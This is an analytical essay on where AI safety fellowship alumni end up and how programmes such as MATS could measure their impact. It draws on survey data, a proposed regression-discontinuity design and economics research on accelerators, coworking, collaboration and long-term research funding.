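Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go*, an independent analysis, examined 647 LinkedIn profiles of alumni from nine fellowships, including MATS, PIBBSS and Pivotal, and found that about 80% were still in AI safety. Clay classified the profiles quickly, partly with AI tools, and warned that the result was only a rough indication. The profiles cover perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. A commenter pointed out that Clay had found only 218 of MATS's 446 fellows, and suspected that many of the others had left the field and no longer mentioned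 MATS.

Clay also found that 11.1% of fellows went on to another fellowship, though only 6.9% of those from MATS did. Repeat fellows may be using fellowships to stay independent, since each one provides a few more months of pay and a new mentor. Another commenter wondered how many took another fellowship mainly for the money and would have been better off with a grant.

### The people who didn't answer

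The 2024 survey's response rate of 46% implies that about 157 people had taken part in the four cohorts, of whom 85 didn't reply. The table shows the possible results if none of the 85 were in alignment and if all of them were. In the first two rows, the highest figure assumes that all 85 were in that row's group.

| | Respondents | Lowest possible share of all 157 | Highest possible share of all 157 |
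|---|---|---|---|
| Working or interning on alignment | 35 | 22% | 76% |
| Researching alignment independently | 21 | 13% | 68% |
| Either | 56 | 36% | 90% |

The share still in alignment could therefore have been anywhere from 36% to 90%. Neither extreme is likely. People who have left the field have less reason to fill in a survey about it, but busy researchers ignore surveys too. If the people who didn't reply were half as likely as the respondents to be in alignment, the true share was about 57%, which is still a majority but well below the 78% among respondents.

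The figure for independent research could be too high or too low. A researcher living on grants might answer readily to stay on good terms with a programme that could help later, while one who is isolated and has little to report might not want to answer.

Programmes can avoid much of this problem by looking people up, since employers and publications are usually public. MATS was already doing this for its alumni when it published the survey. Independent researchers are harder to trace, because someone with no employer and no recent paper may be working on a hard problem or may have given up.

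### Why a complete count wouldn't be enough

Even if MATS knew what every former fellow was doing, and 80% were in AI safety, the programme might have changed very few careers. Many fellows might have entered the field anyway, like AI Safety Camp's participants, especially as MATS is far more selective. In the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without any stipend.

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, considers that 30% possibly the most significant finding in MATS's report, because people so motivated are the most likely to have found another way into alignment. The paper examines 17 programmes, including MATS, Astra, PIBBSS and the Anthropic Fellows Program. None had published a comparison with similar people who didn't take part, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their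 claims. Programmes that discussed what would have happened without them had only asked their participants.

Participants' guesses about what they would have done without a programme have some value. Hobbhahn, for example, says that Apollo Research wouldn't exist without MATS, and a founder knows a good deal about how their organisation started. But people are poor judges of such hypotheticals, and someone grateful to a programme may give it too much credit.

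Ryan Kidd of MATS answered that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it doesn't expect that all of them would have failed without it. This is a reasonable aim, and saving a year matters a lot to someone who thinks powerful AI is only a few years away. In the 2024 survey, 24% of respondents said MATS had brought a publication forward by at least a month, but only a comparison group could show whether they were right about this too.

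A placement also adds little if the employer would otherwise have hired someone equally good. Thomas-Walters found no programme that had published evidence on this. The audit cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, while the field is short of senior mentors and experienced managers. If that is right, employers can probably replace many junior researchers fairly easily. One commenter objected that fellowships also save employers the work of finding and testing candidates, and Thomas-Walters agreed that this was a benefit.

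### Applicants just above and below the line

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing the applicants a programme only just admitted with those it only just rejected, much as PIBBSS could have done with the applicants it couldn't afford to take. The study would take four steps:

1. Retrieve the scores that applicants received in a past round.
2. Choose the outcome before looking at the data, for example full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision.
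3. Find out from public records what the people on each side of the line were doing by then.
4. Compare the two groups, or, with enough people, plot the outcome against the score and test for a sudden jump at the line.

The version with the plot is called regression discontinuity. Applicants with higher scores tend to do better anyway, so only a jump in outcomes exactly at the admission cutoff counts as an effect of admission.

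MATS has much of the data it would need to compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. According to *MATS fellow selection*, about 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and about 600 reached the final stage, where mentors ranked them. MATS then made about 120 offers and put 63 people on a waiting list. In three earlier cohorts, applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. Small differences between applications are therefore a poor guide to who will do well, so applicants just above and just below the cutoff are a fairly good match.

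The study would need to compare people on the waiting list with the lowest-ranked people who got offers. The cut-off for reaching the final stage was based on a numerical score, which suits the method, but mentors almost never ranked the people who had only just passed it, so a comparison there would mostly be between two groups of rejected applicants. The waiting-list comparison is more open to bias, because a mentor may have seen a real difference that no score recorded. That bias would probably favour the programme, so finding no difference would be more informative than finding a small one.

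One cohort would be too small to compare the groups reliably. With 63 people in each group and about 70% of them ending up in AI safety, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 16 percentage points. Combining four cohorts of that size would reduce this to about eight. Most programmes are much smaller than MATS, so Thomas-Walters recommends pooling their data.

Some rejected applicants also apply again or join another fellowship. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the summer 2026 applicants, about 26%, had applied before. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes being rejected by Astra, OpenAI's safety fellowship and eight of nine MATS mentor groups before being accepted by the ninth. A study comparing Astra's fellows with its rejected applicants could count this person as rejected, even though they received much the same help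 from MATS. The comparison would then understate the effect of a fellowship relative to working alone.

Even so, the design is unusually well suited to testing whether supervision helps independent researchers. In an older comment, Kidd wrote that many people MATS rejects are very proficient, and that independent research is a worse option for them. Some presumably do independent research anyway. A study could record which rejected applicants worked alone, and have experts who don't know who was admitted judge everyone's research. The main comparison would still have to include all the rejected applicants, because those who chose to work alone may differ from the rest.

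No programme seems to have published such a study. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, said in its reply to the audit that it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort. Kidd said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results.

Some commenters had suggested choosing fellows by lottery, but Kidd was unenthusiastic. He argued that every cohort matters when powerful AI may be only years away, that unpaid mentors wouldn't accept fellows they hadn't chosen, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear. These are serious objections to a lottery, but they hardly apply to a study of past applicants, which, as Thomas-Walters pointed out, wouldn't change who gets in or take up any mentor's time. A programme would need the applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data,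 which an organisation of MATS's size could manage.

A better objection is that the people near the admissions cutoff may not be the ones who matter. A member of ML4Good's staff wrote that its courses of about 15 people are mostly for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. The study would not measure the effect on those three. Thomas-Walters replied that such strong applicants would probably have succeeded without the programme. Either could be right, but the result would still help a funder decide whether to pay for 20 more places.

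### Success or loss

People who want more researchers in supervised jobs will see Astra's 80% as excellent, but those who want unusual research to survive may worry, because being hired can end work that only an independent researcher would do.

Fellows taking jobs can be seen as a success because most of those in the 2024 extension hoped for a job in an organisation, and several former fellows found independent work lonely or stressful. A job gives them permanently what the cohort gave them for a few months, including regular criticism, a manager and a salary. They give up some freedom, but many never wanted much of it. On this view, it would be more worrying if most fellows stayed independent, particularly if they had applied for jobs and failed to get them.

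Most fellows also have no research agenda of their own to lose by taking a job. At MATS and Anthropic, they usually develop a project from a mentor's ideas, and a fellow who then joins the mentor's organisation may continue the same work.

It can be seen as a loss because employers hire for the research they already want to do. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, host Nathan Labenz explains that MATS distinguishes "Connectors", who define new research agendas, from "Iterators", who develop existing ones through experiments. Organisations have mostly wanted Iterators, though this is starting to change as they grow and AI does more of the programming. A fellow with a strange theory therefore has a good reason to become an Iterator. This may be sensible for the fellow but bad for the field, which loses a line of research nobody else was pursuing.

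A hiring rate doesn't measure this loss, and can even rise because of it. Suppose 10 of 100 fellows each arrive with a research agenda that no employer wants, and 70 of the other 90 find jobs. If the 10 keep their agendas, the hiring rate is 70%. If they all give them up and take ordinary jobs, it rises to 80%. If other good candidates would have filled those ten jobs anyway, the field has lost ten research agendas and gained almost nothing.

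Founding an organisation is one way to get a salary without giving up an agenda. Shai did so with Simplex, and Jesse Hoogland, another MATS alumnus, co-founded Timaeus to study how neural networks develop during training. Hoogland thought something like this agenda would have emerged anyway, but that MATS had probably brought it forward by more than a year. MATS added a track for founders in autumn 2026. The track helps people who can raise money and manage staff, but a theorist who wants to spend two years on a difficult definition may be unable or unwilling to do either.

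Kidd suggested a more direct remedy in a comment collected in *All of Ryan Kidd's Comments + Replies*. He agreed with a critic that fellows shouldn't feel pushed into competitive grant applications so early in their careers, and he wanted some of them to have one or two years of unconditional funding to explore different directions without six-month grant deadlines. The longer MATS extension and the new Residency partly provide this, though both still select the people they support.

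The success reading is more convincing for most fellows, who wanted a job and were working on a mentor's question. The loss reading applies to a minority, but nobody has published a count of them. A programme could start counting with little effort by asking each new fellow which question they would work on if money were no object, then checking two years later whether they, or anyone else, were still working on it.

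## Studies of similar arrangements outside AI safety

Economists have studied start-up founders, medical researchers and inventors using the kinds of comparisons that AI safety programmes have yet to publish. Some of these studies separate forms of support that a fellowship usually combines, such as money, desks, introductions and supervision. But they measure results that are easy to count, like investment or citations, and an alignment researcher's best result in a year may be a better definition of a problem.

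### Cash and a desk, with and without supervision

Start-Up Chile is a government programme that gives young companies from around the world about $40,000 and desks in a shared office for six months, without taking any shares. Two months in, most of the companies compete for a place in what Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee call the entrepreneurship school (*The effects of business accelerators on venture performance*, 2017). About a fifth of the competitors get in. Those that do meet for 30 minutes every month with staff, other founders and industry experts to set goals and discuss their progress. They also represent the programme at public events, meet its prominent visitors and appear on its website.

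Judges try to pick the best companies, so companies admitted to the school would probably do better than the others even if it taught them nothing. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee therefore used regression discontinuity to look for a jump in later success at the admission cut-off. Thomas-Walters proposed the same method for AI safety fellowships.

Real programmes don't follow their cut-offs perfectly. At Start-Up Chile, the school's cut-off was an informal one, a judges' score of 3.6, and reaching it raised a company's chance of entering the school by 52 percentage points, not 100. To estimate the school's effect, the researchers therefore have to divide the jump in success by the jump in the chance of admission. They estimated that the school raised a company's chance of getting more funding by 21 points, which corresponds to a jump of about 11 points at the cut-off (11 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 21).

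The programme also had a cut-off for admission. Outside experts ranked the applicants, and usually about 100 places were available. The table compares the two results.

| | Cash and a desk | School, in addition to cash and a desk |
|---|---|---|
| Companies in the sample | 3,258 applicants | 276 participants who competed for a place |
| Rise in the chance of admission at the cut-off | 17 points | 52 points |
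| Effect on the chance of raising more money | No clear effect | Up 21 points |
| Effect on the average amount raised | No clear effect | From $37,000 to $112,000 |
| Effect on the average number of employees | No clear effect | From 0.9 to 1.8 |
| Effect on survival | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Simply comparing companies that took part with those that didn't would have made cash and desks look useful. Participants were 5.6 percentage points more likely to raise money later, even after allowing for differences such as the founder's age and earlier funding. Among companies near the cut-off, that advantage was no longer clear. AI safety fellows have high success rates, but their advantage might also shrink if they were compared with applicants who narrowly missed selection.

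The evidence isn't strong enough to conclude that money and a desk are useless without supervision. Crossing the first cut-off changed a company's chance of taking part by only 17 percentage points, so the calculation multiplies any random difference between companies on either side by about six. The estimates varied a lot and sometimes changed sign. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee calculated, however, that they had enough data to detect an effect in most versions of the analysis. They thought it more likely that the help had made good companies succeed sooner and bad ones fail sooner, leaving the average unchanged.

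The result for the school is also fragile. Only 59 companies attended. If the school had no effect, chance would produce a difference in fundraising at least this large about 7% of the time. Leaving out a single influential company raises that figure to 11–12%. The estimated effect of 21 points is also more than twice the 9-point difference in a simple comparison of companies that did and didn't attend. The researchers suggest that borderline companies had the most to learn, which is plausible, but an estimate from so few companies could also be too high by chance.

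Even if the school worked, the meetings may not have been the reason. Each company had one 30-minute meeting a month for the remaining four months, or about two hours in total. It would be remarkable if that tripled a company's fundraising. Publicity, introductions to investors or the prestige of being selected could do it more easily. A 2015 draft, *Business Accelerators and New-Venture Performance*, credited mentoring and speculated that accountability was part of the explanation. The later version concludes that the setting can't separate the possible causes. Leatherbee was on Start-Up Chile's advisory board during the research.

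For alignment, this is a modest reason to offer regular meetings along with a grant or a desk. An independent researcher's next grant is the closest equivalent to a start-up's fundraising, and a well-known programme's name could help win it without improving the research. Founders can also learn from customers whether they are on the right track, while a theorist may have only the person at the meeting to ask. A funder could isolate the effect of meetings better than Start-Up Chile did by giving some grantees a monthly meeting but no publicity.

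### How near a colleague has to be

The value of a place in a shared office may depend on who sits nearby. *Proximate (Co-)Working* (Roche, Oettl and Catalini, 2023) covers 251 start-ups in a large American coworking building from August 2014 to January 2017. When a room became free, it went to a company on the waiting list, so companies had little chance to choose their neighbours.

A 2022 draft, *(Co-)Working in Close Proximity*, describes this assignment as random, which slightly overstates it because the managers gave technology companies priority over service providers and considered whether a company was local. But companies near each other were no more alike than other pairs in the characteristics the researchers checked, so the comparison is probably fair.

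The researchers used records of the software behind each company's website, such as tools for analysing visits or tracking errors. They counted how often a company began using software that another company on the same floor already had. The chance of this was 2.5 percentage points higher if the two companies' rooms were within 20 metres of each other on foot. Beyond 20 metres, being on the same floor made no difference.

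Shared kitchens and sitting areas extended the range of the effect. According to NBER's *Startup Chemistry and the Coworking Environment*, companies 21 to 30 metres apart showed an effect only if the shortest route between them passed through a common area, in which case it was more than four points.

Neighbours mattered most when a company had many products to choose from, and not at all when it had few. This makes sense, since a neighbour's experience is most useful when the choice is hard. Proximity also added more for pairs of companies in different markets (3.7 points) than for pairs in similar ones (about 1.4). This is some evidence against filling an office mostly with people who study how agents work, as one Lightcone member advised.

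Roche and colleagues also found that companies with moderately varied neighbours did best at raising money, but only if they went to the building's weekly lunch. This is much weaker evidence than the result about distance, because companies chose whether to attend the lunch, and sociable founders may be better at persuading investors.

The main finding probably applies to everyday choices in running experiments, such as which program to use for training a small model. It also gives LISA a practical reason to consider where to put the kitchens in its new six-floor building. It is compatible with Pace's impression that few collaborations began at the Lightcone Offices, because people can start using a tool they saw in the next room without starting a project together.

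It's less clear that borrowing is good. The study counted what companies copied, but it couldn't show whether they had learned something or were just following their neighbours. If everyone in an alignment office adopted a neighbour's research agenda, the same method would record a large benefit, though Habryka might call it conformity. A theorist also can't adopt a new mathematical framework as quickly as a company can install a tracking tool, so the 20-metre limit may not apply to theoretical ideas.

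### What one evening of introductions can do

Retreats and conferences bring researchers together more cheaply than an office does. *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* (Boudreau, Brady and colleagues, 2017) tested how much a short meeting could encourage collaboration at Harvard Medical School in early 2012. The school was offering $50,000 grants for new uses of medical imaging, and applicants had to attend one of three evening events.

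The 402 participants were mostly staff of Harvard's hospitals. The organisers randomly assigned each person to one of four rooms for the evening, where they discussed posters of their ideas for 90 minutes. Afterwards, everyone received a booklet with all the posters and contact details. Pairs who had shared a room therefore differed from pairs who had not mainly in having had a chance to talk.

Among pairs who attended on the same night, 0.28% of those in the same room later applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of those in different rooms, an increase of 75%. That increase amounts to only about eight pairs, since 19 pairs from the same room applied together and about 11 would have done so anyway. The paper's range for the increase is 4% to 112%. In the simplest comparison, the result is significant only at the 10% level, so the data don't quite rule out no effect by the usual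 5% standard.

A room of 33 people has 528 possible pairs. At these rates, 90 minutes together produces about 0.6 extra joint applications per room. That could be well worth an evening, but a single event is unlikely to produce many new teams.

Most of the increase came from people in the same clinical area, such as two cancer researchers, whose chance of applying together rose from 0.35% to 0.94%. People who had previously written a paper together were far more likely to apply together, and sharing a room had only about 1% as large an effect as past co-authorship. Boudreau and colleagues also found no difference between reviewers' scores for applications from same-room pairs and others, so the meetings may have increased the number of joint applications without improving their quality.

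A longer follow-up was less encouraging about collaboration. *Engineering serendipity* (Lane, Ganguli and colleagues, 2020) examined what 306 participants, whose electronic badges had recorded whom they talked to face to face, published from 2013 to 2018. On average, being in the same room had no detectable effect on how many papers two people wrote together.

Lane and colleagues did find differences between types of pair. People in the same field wrote fewer papers together if they had talked, although being in the same clinical area had made a joint application more likely at first. People whose fields partly overlapped wrote about 1.2 more papers together if they had talked, but only about 300 pairs (1.9%) were of this type, and the likely range was from 0.2 fewer papers to 2.6 more. The same approach predicts that two people in the same field who talked would cite each other −2.2 times.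 Citations can't be negative, so the exact sizes of these effects aren't believable, though the lack of an average effect is easier to trust.

Talking did help scientists learn from each other when they already had a moderate number of research topics in common. The share of their later topics that came from the other person rose from 4.1% to 7.7%, or about six extra subject keywords per scientist, roughly as many as a library assigns to one paper. Like the coworking study, this result suggests that people learn most from someone who isn't too similar, though a conversation still needs some common ground.

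PIBBSS's quarterly retreats gave people more time to talk than the Harvard events did. An independent researcher may also have more to gain from each meeting than the Harvard scientists, who already had colleagues and could look one another up in a database. But the scientists had a strong reason to find a partner, because every application had to include at least two people. Most alignment researchers lack such a reason.

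Organisers who want more collaboration could pay for it directly. *Using social network analysis to design and evaluate CTSA pilot programs* (Okraku, Leone Sciabolazza et al., 2018) describes a trial at the University of Florida that randomly chose one research community from each of several matched pairs. In each chosen community, the trial offered two researchers who hadn't worked together for three years a financial incentive to collaborate. An alignment funder with a few dozen grantees could try something similar, though it would need to judge the resulting research as well as count joint papers. A theorist may get more from one good objection than from a coauthor, and neither measure would capture that benefit.

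### Inventors without a team or an employer

Some defenders of solo alignment research accept that it fails more often but hope it also produces more breakthroughs. Singh and Fleming tested this idea on inventors in *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs* (2010), using more than half a million patents. They measured a patent's impact by how often later patents cited it.

Lone inventors were more likely than teams to produce inventions with very little impact and less likely to produce breakthroughs. Inventors with no organisation behind them, who most resemble independent researchers, did especially badly.

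Singh and Fleming proposed two reasons. Colleagues reject weak ideas early, which prevents the worst results. People with different knowledge have more ideas to combine, which makes the best results more likely. The variety of team members' technical experience and the size of their networks of outside collaborators explained only part of the advantage.

Nobody randomly assigned these inventors to work alone. Someone without an employer may have less money, worse equipment and no patent lawyer, and may have ended up alone because companies didn't want to hire them. Large companies also employ many people who know about their colleagues' patents and may cite them. The gap therefore combines the effect of working alone with the effects of these other differences. A grant and a workplace might remove some of these disadvantages without giving the inventor a team.

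The results also depend on the measure. Lone inventors did worse on citations, but the study Physics World reported found that single-author papers in science were more likely to be highly disruptive. A researcher who starts a strange new agenda that attracts three followers will get few citations, even if the agenda later proves essential.

*Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions* (Chan, Mihm and Sosa, 2021) challenges the widely accepted view that teams are better at producing breakthroughs. One good reason to expect exceptions is that some problems are hard to divide. A team can design a phone by giving the battery to one engineer and the antenna to another, but it can't easily split up the question of what it means for a machine to have a goal. One person may need to keep the whole problem in mind. Much theoretical alignment research is like this, so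 I think the patent results are a poor guide to whether theorists should work in teams.

They may be a better guide to whether theorists need critics. A person can reject a weak idea without joining the project, and Wentworth gets such criticism from his readers. If catching bad ideas early is a large part of how teams help inventors, a mentor or a few well-informed colleagues could do it while leaving the researcher in charge of the question. The second advantage, combining different kinds of knowledge, is harder to get from outsiders because they would have to know the problem well enough to contribute to it.

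### Long funding and patience with failure

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, gives selected biologists and medical researchers flexible, long-term funding. It tolerates early failure, gives researchers detailed feedback and judges them on long-term success. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder, pays for most similar research through grants that have shorter review cycles and require researchers to define their results in advance. An NIH grantee whose project fails may not get the next grant.

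*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists under these two systems. The HHMI group was appointed from 1993 to 1995. As Slate explained, the comparison group had won other prestigious early-career awards, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships. Expert judges had also considered these winners exceptional, so the comparison was much fairer than one with ordinary grantees.

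The researchers also gave more weight to NIH-funded scientists whose earlier careers most resembled those of the HHMI appointees. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, not just their later output, so a scientist who had always published more than average would not make HHMI look effective simply by continuing to do so.

Azoulay and colleagues found that the HHMI scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group. The HHMI scientists also changed the direction of their research in ways that suggested they were exploring new questions. This is especially relevant to the fourth premise of the case for intermediate structures, that these structures restrict freedom less than a job does, because it suggests that an institution can review people seriously while making them more adventurous.

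HHMI's selection may still explain some of the difference. Its judges could have recognised scientists who were about to do something important, even if their publication records looked no better than other people's. An HHMI appointment is also prestigious, which might attract better students and more citations. And because the scientists got long funding, flexibility, feedback and tolerance of failure together, the comparison can't show how much each one helped. For example, long funding might do little without feedback, or feedback might matter little to scientists this good.

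In alignment, the positions most like HHMI's are affiliate positions for experienced researchers, who keep their own agendas while an institution pays and reviews them. They differ from HHMI's most in the length of the funding. Azoulay told MIT News that researchers need time to experiment and have to believe that "short-term failure will not be punished". A PIBBSS affiliate facing a six-month review would find that hard to believe. The one or two years of unconditional funding that Kidd wanted for some fellows would be closer to HHMI's arrangement, as would a long stay in the new MATS Residency.

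The study offers much less support for giving beginners the same freedom. HHMI's scientists already had successful careers, laboratories, students and colleagues. For a beginner like Rmoehn, a patient funder might only delay the discovery that something was wrong.

A patient funder also needs reviewers who can tell a promising failure from a hopeless one. In biology, reviewers can judge whether an experiment was well designed even if it didn't work. A theorist like Wentworth is harder to judge, because experts in alignment disagree about which problems matter. A funder that copied HHMI's terms would need reviewers from different sides of that disagreement, and would have to be willing to renew some people whom half of them would turn down.
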